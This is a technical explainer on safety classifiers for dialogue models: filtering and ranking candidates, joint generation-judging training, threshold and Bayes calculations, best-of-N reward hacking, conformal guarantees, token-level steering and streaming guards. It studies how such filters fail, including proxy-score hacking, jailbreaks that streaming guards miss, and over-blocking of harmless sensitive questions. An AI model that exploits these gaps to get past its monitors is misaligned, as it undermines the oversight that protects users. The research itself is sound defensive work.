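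Both routes also pass on the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses a certain kind of bad medical advice, examples of it stay in the generator's training data, and the run-time filter then misses the same kind of advice in the generator's responses.

Fine-tuning took far less compute and data than pre-training. Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, or about 2,300 chip-hours, while pre-training it took about 1.4 million. The smallest LaMDA, with 2 billion parameters, took three hours to fine-tune on 16 chips. The human-rated examples amounted to a tiny fraction of the pre-training data, and the 2.5 million turns that the classifier scored were about 0.02% of the 13.39 billion turns in the pre-training dialogues.

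### Joint training since 2025

Newer systems use reinforcement learning to train generation and judgement together. In ordinary RLHF, a separate preference model scores the generator's responses, whereas *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write responses and score them.

Their model learns to judge from sets of responses whose correct ranking is already known. It scores the responses, and its reward is the agreement between its ranking and the correct one:

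$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Three responses form three pairs, so putting two pairs in the right order earns a reward of 1/3. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight responses, scores them and uses the scores as rewards for its own writing. Lu and colleagues leave these requests out of the first 100 training steps so that the model can learn to judge before it relies on its judgement. LaMDA's developers put rating first for a similar reason.

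A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained jointly to write responses and predict ratings scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. One trained with a separate preference model scored 42.24. On RewardBench, which tests how well models judge responses, the jointly trained model scored 85.15 and the separate preference model scored 83.55.

These two successes come from different training mixes. The model that scored 85.15 as a judge had no open-ended requests in its training and scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. When Lu and colleagues left out the ranked responses, the model's RewardBench score fell to 62.39. Its score on the safety part of that test was 61.35, below the 65.81 it scored before any of this training. This suggests that a model that scores its own writing still needs to be trained on outside judgements.

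Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models on each task separately to see how it affected the other. They used maths problems, where a program can check every answer. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only to solve problems barely changed its score for judging another model's solutions, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it only to judge raised that score to 62.3%. The model trained only to judge was also slightly better at solving problems, averaging 21.7% against 20.2%.

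They then compared ways of combining the tasks:

| Training | Problems solved, 1.5B model | Problems solved, 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving only | 20.2% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 38.4% |
| Both tasks in every step | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 40.3% |

Alternating between the two tasks worked best at both model sizes. Including both tasks in every step produced a worse 7-billion-parameter model than training on solving alone. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model first to judge and then to solve, and reports higher accuracy on maths with responses about 42% shorter.

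Learning safety ratings may make a dialogue model write safer responses, but maths is a more favourable case. Checking a solution uses much of the same knowledge as finding one, and rewarding a model for correct solutions trains it to use that knowledge when it writes. A dialogue model could learn to recognise insults reliably and still write them, because the rating loss doesn't penalise writing them.

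### How training goes wrong

Only 13.5% of LaMDA's rated responses were unsafe, so a classifier that gave every response a safety score of 0.86 would be right 86% of the time. It would also be well calibrated, but no threshold could separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Developers need to check what share of the unsafe responses the classifier catches, because they can't detect this failure from overall accuracy.

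A common remedy is to train on equal numbers of good and bad examples, which both Chen and colleagues and Sareen and colleagues did. But this distorts the scores, because the classifier learns that half of all responses are bad. If the true share of safe responses is 86%, the corrected score s′ follows from

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{0.86}{0.14}$$

A score of 0.50 from the balanced classifier corresponds to an actual probability of 0.86, and a score of 0.80 to 0.96. Temperature scaling alone can't correct this because it leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged. The same problem arises when a filter moves from provocative test conversations to ordinary ones, where unsafe responses are rarer.

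Emphasizing one task in training can also make the model worse at the other. When Sareen and colleagues increased the weight on judging under one training algorithm, the model's accuracy as a judge rose from about 50% to 80%, but its accuracy at solving problems fell from about 54% to 35%. Under another algorithm, problem-solving accuracy was highest at a weight of about 1 and declined only slightly at higher weights. No weight suits every system, and the total loss can fall while one task gets worse, so developers have to track the two tasks separately on unseen examples.

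Label tokens can leak into responses, so that a user sees a reply ending in "UNSAFE 0". LaMDA's format gives some protection because the loss excludes the attribute name, so the model is never trained to write "UNSAFE" after a response. A bug in selecting which tokens the loss includes would remove that protection. Developers can search sampled responses for labels and block them during response generation. They should also strip labels from users' messages, in case someone types "UNSAFE 0" to confuse the classifier.

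Ratings go out of date, and this is the hardest problem to notice. People rated responses from an early version of LaMDA, and the developers then trained the generator on 800,000 new examples, which changed how it writes. A classifier that does well on the old responses can do badly on the new ones. Liu and colleagues found that the calibration error of the guard model Llama Guard ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which of ten models had written the responses. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a classifier made more and more mistakes when it stayed fixed while the generator trained, but updating both together reduced the mistakes.

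This damage doesn't always occur. Sareen and colleagues used their finished classifier on solutions from the original, untrained model, and it still improved the choice of answers. But developers can't tell from the old ratings alone whether the damage has occurred. They need people to rate a new sample from the final generator, including candidates that the filter would discard, and should fit the temperature and the threshold to those ratings.

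## Filtering and ranking candidates at run time

After training, the developers have a model that can write and score responses, and a threshold fitted to newly rated examples. They still need a procedure for choosing one reply from several scored candidates.

### The procedure

For each context, a system like LaMDA does the following:

1. It samples N candidates from the generator.
2. It scores each one for safety and for three kinds of quality: how sensible, specific and interesting raters would find it.
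3. It discards every candidate whose safety score is below the threshold.
4. It ranks the others by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where each P is a predicted probability.
5. It sends the top candidate, or a fallback if no candidate is left.

Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness three times the weight of each of the other two because this worked well on all their measures. But sensibleness alone isn't enough, because a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it.

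Here are three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Safety | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Quality total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.25 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all three candidates pass and the system sends C. A threshold of 0.9 removes C, so the system sends B. At 0.95, only A is left.

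The ranking does not use the safety score. At the lowest threshold, the user gets candidate C, although the model estimates a 40% chance that raters would call it unsafe. At the highest threshold, the user gets a response that is safe and sensible but vague and dull. When there are several candidates, a strict filter usually lowers the quality of the response but still leaves the user with one.

### How many unsafe responses get through

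Suppose 12% of candidates are unsafe, and the classifier catches 70% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the share of survivors that are unsafe:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.12 \times 0.30}{0.12 \times 0.30 + 0.88 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.036}{0.872} = 4.1\%$$

The filter has cut the unsafe share by about two thirds. Now take a context in which 95% of candidates are unsafe, perhaps because the user has spent ten turns coaxing the model into abuse:

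$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.285}{0.3325} = 86\%$$

The classifier is equally accurate in both contexts, but the filter's results also depend on how many of the generator's candidates are unsafe. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is unsafe by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. This lowers the unsafe share from 12% to 4.1% in the first context, but only from 95% to about 86% in the second. To get the second context down to 4.1%, the classifier would have to catch 99.8% of unsafe candidates.

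Sampling more candidates doesn't fix this. With 16 candidates, at least one passes 99.8% of the time even in the bad context, so the user almost always gets a reply, usually an unsafe one.

A developer could make better use of the failures by counting them. On average, the classifier flags about 11 of the 16 candidates in the bad context and only two in the ordinary one. If the system sent a fallback whenever more than half the candidates failed, it would do so seven times out of eight in the bad context and less than once in 20,000 times in the ordinary one. These rates would hold only if the classifier's mistakes were independent. In practice the mistakes cluster, because a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless answer about overdoses will probably flag the next, so this rule would also turn away some people with legitimate questions.

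The 4.1% also depends on safe and unsafe survivors being equally likely to rank first. With 16 candidates in the ordinary context, there is a 44% chance that at least one unsafe candidate survives (1 − 0.964¹⁶), so 44% of delivered responses would be unsafe if unsafe survivors always ranked first, and almost none would be if they always ranked last.

LaMDA's ranking could make the responses users receive either more or less likely to be unsafe than the full set of responses that pass the filter. "Uranium." is not a sensible answer to a medical question and should rank low. But Thoppilan and colleagues told raters to mark a response as interesting if it was likely to "catch someone's attention", or if it was unexpected or witty. A cruel joke can be all of these, so it could rank high. Because the unsafe share of responses that pass the filter can be misleading, developers need people to rate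 the responses that users actually receive.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold is a judgement about how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. Let H be the cost of sending an unsafe response and D the cost of discarding a safe one. If a candidate has a calibrated safety score s, sending it has an expected cost of (1 − s)H, and discarding it has an expected cost of sD. Sending is the cheaper choice when

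$$s > \frac{H}{H + D}$$

In the worked example, a developer who picks a threshold of 0.5 is therefore treating showing an unsafe response as no worse than rejecting a safe one. Picking 0.9 means treating it as nine times as bad, and picking 0.95 means treating it as 19 times as bad. These ratios hold only if the scores are calibrated.

H depends on the type of harm. Mild profanity and instructions for making a poison are both unsafe under LaMDA's objectives, but blocking the poison instructions justifies losing more answers. This is a reason to predict each safety objective separately and set stricter thresholds for those that cover more dangerous harms.

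The effect of wrongly flagging a safe response depends on how many other candidates are available. In the ordinary context above, the classifier wrongly flags less than one of the 16 candidates on average, and the system sends another safe one instead. If the system writes only one response, the same 5% error rate blocks one safe reply in 20. A system with many candidates can therefore use a stricter threshold.

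Generating extra candidates doesn't help when the classifier flags a whole topic. If it has learned to associate any mention of suicide with harm, it may reject all 16 responses to someone who asks how to support a friend grieving a suicide. This over-blocking barely changes the average over all conversations, so developers need to measure it on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

### Fallbacks and the cost of extra candidates

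When a filter flags an output, Google advises developers to return an error message or a pre-written reply, or to try the prompt again, since the same prompt sometimes produces a different output. If one candidate in eight fails, the failure is probably bad luck and a second attempt will usually pass. If most candidates fail, a pre-written reply is safer, because retrying until one passes risks selecting an unsafe response that the classifier fails to detect. Sending the candidate with the highest safety score when even that score is below the threshold defeats the purpose of the threshold.

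Generating extra candidates takes more computation. A system that samples 16 responses of 50 tokens each generates 800 tokens to deliver 50. In LaMDA, scoring the candidates adds little computation. The chips can generate the candidates in parallel, so the delay grows much less than the computation, but the user can't see the first word until the system has finished and scored the longest candidate. Some newer methods avoid this wait by checking a response while the model is still generating it.

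The alternative is to generate one candidate at a time and stop at the first that passes. This takes 1.15 attempts on average in the ordinary context and three in the bad one. It takes much less computation than generating 16 candidates every time, but it yields only one passing candidate, so there are no others to rank it against for quality.

### Thresholding compared with best-of-N

A system can return the first response that passes the filter or the highest-scoring of N responses. Both methods are forms of rejection sampling, but they change the system's output in different ways. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares them mathematically.

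They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(y) is the probability that the generator writes response y, and q(y) is the probability that the whole system delivers it, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of 0 means selection has changed nothing. Researchers usually want to improve responses with as little divergence as possible, because a system that stays close to the generator is more likely to keep its other abilities.

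For thresholding, let the pass probability w be the chance that a single candidate meets the threshold. The system never delivers a response that fails, and every response that passes becomes 1/w times as likely as before, so the divergence is exactly −log w. It is 0.14 nats in the ordinary context, where w is 0.872, and 1.10 nats in the bad context.

For best-of-N, the literature had long used the formula

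$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives 1.84 nats at N = 16. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper limit. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N soon picks the good one nearly every time, and the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is close to the truth when the model has so many possible responses that it rarely writes the same one twice, which is normal in open conversation. It is too high for questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

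They also compared win rates, meaning how often the scorer would prefer the system's response to an ordinary sample from the generator. This table sets the threshold so that both methods have the same divergence:

| | Threshold, repeated until one passes | Best-of-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence | 1.84 nats | up to 1.84 nats |
| Win rate | 92.0% | up to 94.1% |
| Candidates needed | 6.3 on average | 16 |

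Best-of-N performs slightly better at the same divergence, but thresholding needs far fewer samples. Beirami and colleagues reached the same general conclusion and suggested combining the two methods.

LaMDA combined filtering and ranking. It removed candidates that scored below a safety threshold, then returned the remaining candidate with the highest quality score. If 14 of 16 candidates pass, filtering adds about 0.13 nats of divergence from the model's original distribution of responses, and ranking adds up to 1.71. Nearly all of the change in ordinary conversation therefore comes from ranking.

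### Why the highest score can go to a bad response

Every scorer makes mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring response out of many tends to select one that the scorer has overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

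Suppose one candidate in 200 is a bad response that scores higher than any good one. A system that sends its first candidate delivers a bad response of this kind 0.5% of the time. Best-of-16 delivers one 7.7% of the time, and best-of-512 does so 92% of the time. Meena's responses became less sensible as the number of candidates rose from 20 to 400, which is a milder version of the same effect.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal way of responding. Leaving out constant factors, the expected loss in true quality is at most

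$$R\,\frac{C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

R is the highest possible quality score, and ε is the scorer's typical error on the generator's ordinary responses. C measures how rarely the generator produces good responses. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term grows with N, because a larger sample also contains more of the unusual responses that the scorer gets wrong. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss does grow this way.

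The formula also shows more precisely why choosing from more candidates is a poor substitute for a better generator in bad contexts. If the ideal is the generator's own output with the unsafe responses removed, C is one divided by the share of responses that are safe, so C is 1.14 in the ordinary context and 20 in the bad one. The bad context would need about 18 times as many candidates to make the first term equally small, and its second term would then be about four times as large.

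Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N increases or changes direction exactly once. They call the rise and fall "inevitable", but their theorem also allows quality to improve forever, to fall from the start, or to fall and then rise. The theorem does guarantee that any peak a developer finds is the only one.

In one experiment, a small language model wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A preference model provided the "true" scores, and much smaller models were trained to reproduce its choices, in some runs from data in which 25% of the labels were wrong. In some of these runs, the true score of the selected response rose and then fell as the number of candidates, N, increased. The test is clean, but it measures quality only by the preference model's scores.

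The effect also appears on questions with known answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 candidate answers to each question, and a preference model chose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

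Their remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict the preference model's internal state, using only typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unlike those, so they used its prediction error α as a measure of how unusual a response is, and selected the candidate with the highest value of

$$\text{score} - \lambda\alpha$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. They also tried ignoring the preference model altogether and choosing the most typical response:

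| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Typicality alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty largely solves the problem on GSM8K, the only data Yu and colleagues trained the network on. On BIG-Bench Hard, typicality alone did best by a wide margin, so the preference model was making the choice worse, and a penalty could only reduce that harm.

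Other remedies don't always choose the highest-scoring candidate. Huang and colleagues accept candidates at random, with a probability that rises with the score, so no single high score can dominate. They proved that for a fixed setting, the method's guaranteed level of quality doesn't fall as N grows, but the best setting depends on the scorer's error, which developers have to estimate. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative in practice because it holds back all unusual responses, including good ones.

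Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds the N at which true quality peaks. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N that picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In a test where the scorer was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, the softer version gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates. HedgeTune needs a sample of true scores, which for a dialogue model means more human ratings or a more expensive judge.

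All these experiments concern maths, reasoning or general quality, but they support using LaMDA's design for safety, which removes candidates below a safety threshold and then ranks the rest, over sending the candidate with the highest safety score. If the safety classifier wrongly gives a high score to one unsafe candidate in 200, best-of-N on that score becomes more likely to pick such a candidate as N grows. A threshold also lets these candidates through, but their share of the candidates that pass doesn't grow with N. The ranking can still favour them, which is a good reason to keep N moderate.

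### Statistical guarantees and what they assume

Developers can use conformal prediction to choose a threshold with a provable error rate. Suppose they have 199 candidates that raters labelled unsafe. They sort these by safety score and keep a new candidate only if it scores above the tenth highest. If a new unsafe candidate comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions in the order, so its chance of passing is 10/200, or 5%.

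The proof doesn't require a good classifier. If the classifier is bad, the tenth-highest score will be very high, and the filter will meet its guarantee by discarding most of the safe candidates as well.

The guarantee requires new candidates to resemble the rated ones, which fails when developers update the generator or users learn which requests get past the filter. The 5% is also an average over contexts, so the rate could be far higher for one topic, and it applies to a single candidate. If all 16 candidates for a context are unsafe and the classifier's mistakes are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one passes. A guarantee about what users receive therefore has to cover the whole procedure, including sampling and ranking.

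Recent methods calibrate more of the procedure. *SAFER* (2025) uses held-out data to choose both the number of candidates and the filter's threshold. If the sample contains at least one acceptable answer, the chance that the filter removes all the acceptable ones stays below a level the developer chooses. This guarantee only limits over-blocking, so an unacceptable answer can still get through.

In *C-SafeGen* (2026), a guard model checks each claim for harm as the generator produces it and flags those that score above a risk threshold. A developer can either choose the thresholds and get a certified limit on the output's risk, or specify an acceptable risk and get a set of thresholds that achieve it.

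Some filters remove doubtful claims from a response and keep the rest. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that if such a filter cuts too much, later repairs can't recover what is missing, and using a language model to smooth over the gaps may add new false claims. The paper instead draws complete responses from the part of the model's output that is likely to be correct, which is similar to sampling whole candidates until one passes.

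A different kind of guarantee covers one prompt at a time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to put limits on a probability from counts of successes and failures. For example, if 300 sampled responses to a prompt are all harmless, a developer can be 95% confident that the chance of a harmful one is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless samples.

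Ordinary sampling is very slow at finding rare harms. Nazeri and colleagues speed up the search by using the model's internal state to explore the continuations most likely to turn harmful. This gives a proven minimum for the probability of harm, even when that probability is tiny. The minimum can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the true probability may be higher.

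All of these guarantees depend on who or what decides which responses are harmful, so a filter can meet its 5% target and still let through harmful responses that the raters overlooked.

### Filters in Google's products

Google kept LaMDA's procedure when it turned the research into a product, Bard. *An overview of Bard* (2023) describes a system that drafts several responses, checks them against "predetermined safety parameters" and re-ranks the remaining ones by quality. Bard often showed users more than one draft, according to Google's launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*. This let users do part of the ranking themselves, but it also meant that more than one draft had to be safe.

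Google continued to use this procedure after LaMDA. *An overview of the Gemini app*, which Google last updated in July 2024, still describes generating several drafts, checking each for safety (Google calls this "a double-check") and ranking those that pass, although by then Google was also using RLHF to train the generator. Google also admits to over-blocking, and gives the example of a system that declines a question about one side of an issue but answers the same question about the other, which makes it look biased.

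Companies that build products on Gemini can set the thresholds. Google's *Safety settings*, the current guide for developers, lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the safeguards. For each filter, a developer can block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low, or turn the filter off. Google always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children.

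Google's adjustable filters used to block, by default, any content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, they are off by default, and Google's stated reason is "the model's inherent safety". Google evidently believes that training has made these filters mostly unnecessary. The change is useful evidence of current practice, but it is a company's product decision, and the guide gives no measurements to support it.

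These filters rate the probability of harm, not its severity. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe. Google's cloud service partly addresses this by giving each response both a probability score and a severity score for every category. By default, it blocks the response if either score reaches the chosen level, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

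Unlike LaMDA, both services return an error or an empty reply when a filter blocks a response, rather than the next-best candidate. The developer then has to decide whether to try again. Because there are no spare candidates, each false alarm discards the only answer.

Google's cloud documentation contains what looks like a false positive. The sample code instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. On its strictest settings, the filter blocked the response as harassment, with a probability score of 0.72, although insulting the universe harms nobody. The medium setting would have blocked it too. In another sample run of the same request, on an older model, the harassment score was 0.0003 and the filter allowed the response.

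## Steering or stopping a response while it is being written

Filtering complete candidates wastes computation, because the generator finishes even a response that turns abusive in its third word. Filtering also fails when every candidate is bad, and it delays text that users expect to see immediately. A classifier that runs while the response is being written can avoid much of this by steering the generator towards safer words or stopping it.

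### Choosing each token with two scores

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), from researchers at Meta, builds steering into the dialogue model itself by putting two output layers, or heads, on one shared transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models). The language head gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, as usual. The classifier head gives each token a separate probability that the text would be acceptable if that token came next. Unlike the language probabilities, these don't have to add up to 1, since all the options might be acceptable or none of them.

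To choose a token, the software multiplies the two:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

Z makes the results add up to 1. At γ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule for the probability of the next token given that the text is acceptable. At γ = 0 the classifier has no effect.

Suppose a response so far reads "You're such an" and only three tokens can follow. The example is invented.

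| Next token | Language probability | Classifier probability | Result at γ = 1 | Result at γ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "idiot" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00002 |
| "expert" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| "optimist" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

At γ = 1 the products are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives the results. The insult still comes up one time in ten. At γ = 5, the setting Arora and colleagues chose for safety, it comes up about once in 50,000. But a high γ also magnifies small differences that may only be noise. Because the classifier slightly preferred "expert" to "optimist", "expert" goes from 1.5 times as likely without the classifier to 2.7 times as likely at γ = 5.

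Training minimises the usual weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \gamma L_{\text{class}}$$

This γ is set separately from the one used at run time. The training software alternates between batches of ordinary text, for the language head, and batches of labelled text, for the classifier head. Both losses change the shared transformer. A label on a whole utterance applies to every token in it. At each position, the label covers only the token that came next, so the classifier's scores for other possible next tokens get no direct training. Arora and colleagues therefore tried an extra loss that pulls those scores towards 0.5.

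### FUDGE and PACER

Two earlier methods steer with a separate classifier. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained one on every prefix of each example (its first token, its first two tokens, and so on), labelled with how the finished text turned out, so that it could predict the outcome from a partial text. When a line of verse had to end in a rhyme for "fear", FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which allowed "clear" to follow. FUDGE multiplies the language model's probabilities by the classifier's, as DIRECTOR does at γ = 1, but it has to run the classifier on each possible next token, so Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most likely. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) introduced PACER in *Am I Me or You?* to stop characters in a fantasy game from taking on their partner's identity. PACER reduces computation by rescoring only about ten tokens at about 5% of positions, and then reranks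 the complete candidates.

PACER cut the share of responses with a mistaken identity from 6.5% to 4.3%, while reranking alone cut it to 5.6%. However, people judged 73.9% of PACER's responses good in every respect, compared with 80.3% of the reranked ones, so steering harder towards one goal can make responses worse in other ways.

### DIRECTOR's safety experiment

Arora and colleagues started with a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot trained on Reddit, and gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia as the user's messages. They trained each of the other systems on labelled Wikipedia comments and other safety data, including Xu and colleagues' conversations. They used a safety classifier to judge the responses, and repeated the main comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model.

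| System | Classified safe, 400M | Classified safe, 3B | Seconds per example, 400M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 60.7% | 56.1% | 0.228 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 66.6% | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 59.8% | 1.988 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 71.4% | 3.726 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 86.2% | 0.316 |
| DIRECTOR, language model frozen | 77.5% | not reported | 0.523 |
| DIRECTOR with the extra loss | 93.3% | not reported | 0.286 |

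DIRECTOR was much faster than FUDGE or PACER because its classifier head scores the whole vocabulary at once and reuses the transformer's computation. The smaller timing differences probably mean little, since freezing the language model shouldn't slow down a model with the same structure.

The main text describes the evaluating classifier as independent, but according to an appendix, the reranker used the same model. The reranker therefore chose responses by the same scores that later determined whether they counted as safe. If it always sent the top-scoring candidate, no other reranker could have beaten 74.6% with the same candidates, and every candidate must have failed for the other 25.4% of prompts, which filtering can't fix.

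This makes DIRECTOR's lead over the reranker more impressive, but the reranker had a different disadvantage, since its candidates came from beam search, which tends to produce near-identical responses. Sampling 16 responses, as LaMDA does, might have given it more safe ones to choose from, but nobody tested that here.

The 90.3% probably overstates DIRECTOR's performance, because the evaluating classifier and DIRECTOR's classifier head were trained on the same safety data and are likely to make the same mistakes. FUDGE and PACER were trained on that data too, so the shared data can't explain why DIRECTOR beat them. Setting γ = 5 might explain some of the gap, because the paper describes FUDGE as simply multiplying the two probabilities.

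People also compared DIRECTOR with the baseline on 150 prompts. They judged 107 of DIRECTOR's responses safe, against 54 of the baseline's. The unsafe rate fell from 64% to 29%, a 55% reduction, whereas the classifier's figures imply a 75% reduction. People preferred DIRECTOR's response 67 times and the baseline's 17 times, with 66 ties. This is good evidence that steering reduced abuse. The human check didn't include the other methods, so only the classifier's figures support DIRECTOR's lead over them.

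The effect on quality is less certain. The overlap between the model's words and a person's reply barely changed, but Arora and colleagues measured it on ordinary, non-toxic conversations. DIRECTOR often answered abuse with replies such as "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings," which Arora and colleagues acknowledge can be generic or off the subject. Such replies may be a sensible answer to an insult, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well DIRECTOR would handle bad medical advice, where the harm often depends on a whole sentence.

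In the frozen version, Arora and colleagues trained the language model first and then trained only the classifier head. This guarantees that the language model stays as good as before, whereas without freezing it became slightly worse at predicting text. But freezing cut the share of safe responses from 90.3% to 77.5%, which they attribute to a weaker classifier. In a separate experiment on avoiding contradictions, freezing made almost no difference (91.4% against 92.1%), so its effect depends on the task. Their early tests also suggested that extra layers for the classifier would help.

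### Why a prefix is harder to judge than a finished response

More recent work has focused on guard models that check text as it streams to the user. Most leave the generator's choice of words alone and flag the text when it becomes unsafe. Unlike filters for complete responses, they have to judge a response before the rest of it has been written. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

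Even a perfect classifier can't settle this from the prefix. If p is the prefix and r is a possible continuation, the best possible safety score is an average over everything the generator might write next:

$$s(p) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid p)\, \text{safe}(p, r)$$

Here π is the generator's probability of writing r, and safe(p, r) is 1 if the complete response is safe and 0 if it isn't. If 30% of the continuations are harmful, the correct score is 0.7. Stopping at that point would cut off seven harmless responses for every three harmful ones, while waiting might show the user the harmful part.

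Shuster and colleagues measured a similar difficulty when they trained classifiers to identify which of 427 characters was speaking. A classifier trained on complete utterances was right on 86.5% of complete utterances but only 75.3% of partial ones. Training on partial utterances raised accuracy on partial utterances to 80.5% but lowered it on complete ones to 84.3%.

A streaming guard also has many more chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual scoring rule, under which a response counts as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, independently, it would interrupt 39% of harmless 500-token responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Real mistakes cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but developers still need a rule that ignores isolated flags. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard requires two flagged tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 triggers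 when two consecutive tokens have a harm probability of at least 0.70, or when a single token reaches 0.975, so it can still catch a harmful one-token answer.

According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming guards over-block sensitive but harmless responses and perform worse against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) because they cannot see the rest of the response.

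### Finding the token where harm begins

DIRECTOR copies a response's label to every token, so even a harmless opening word in an unsafe response is marked unsafe. This is reasonable for steering, because the classifier learns how often responses that begin a certain way end up unsafe. But a guard that stops a response must detect when the text itself becomes harmful.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to find the first harmful token in a response without asking people to label tokens. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several language models write continuations, and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard rates the results. The prefix fails this test if at least 85% of the results are rated unsafe or controversial. This test alone would flag some safe prefixes, because certain models produce harmful continuations whatever the text so far. A larger Qwen model therefore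 also judges the prefix by itself, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The harm is taken to start at the first token where the prefix fails both tests, and every token from there on takes the response's unsafe or controversial label.

Even with good labels, a guard can do well in training by judging the user's message and ignoring the response if almost all the unsafe examples are harmful from the start. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 97.8% of the unsafe examples were. Lenin and colleagues tested whether the guard had this problem with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but only one turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the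 harm began.

They then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more responses, pairing each safe response with an unsafe one to the same prompt. About half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. Pairing mattered because an earlier attempt, which relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe responses to match, had halved the false alarms but lowered recall (the share of harmful responses caught) by 17 points. The final guard averages the parameters of the original and the retrained copy.

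### How much accuracy streaming costs

Here are the average F1 scores of Qwen3Guard's two versions on English responses:

| Tested by | Model size | Full response | Streaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard's developers | 0.6B | 82.0 | 79.2 |
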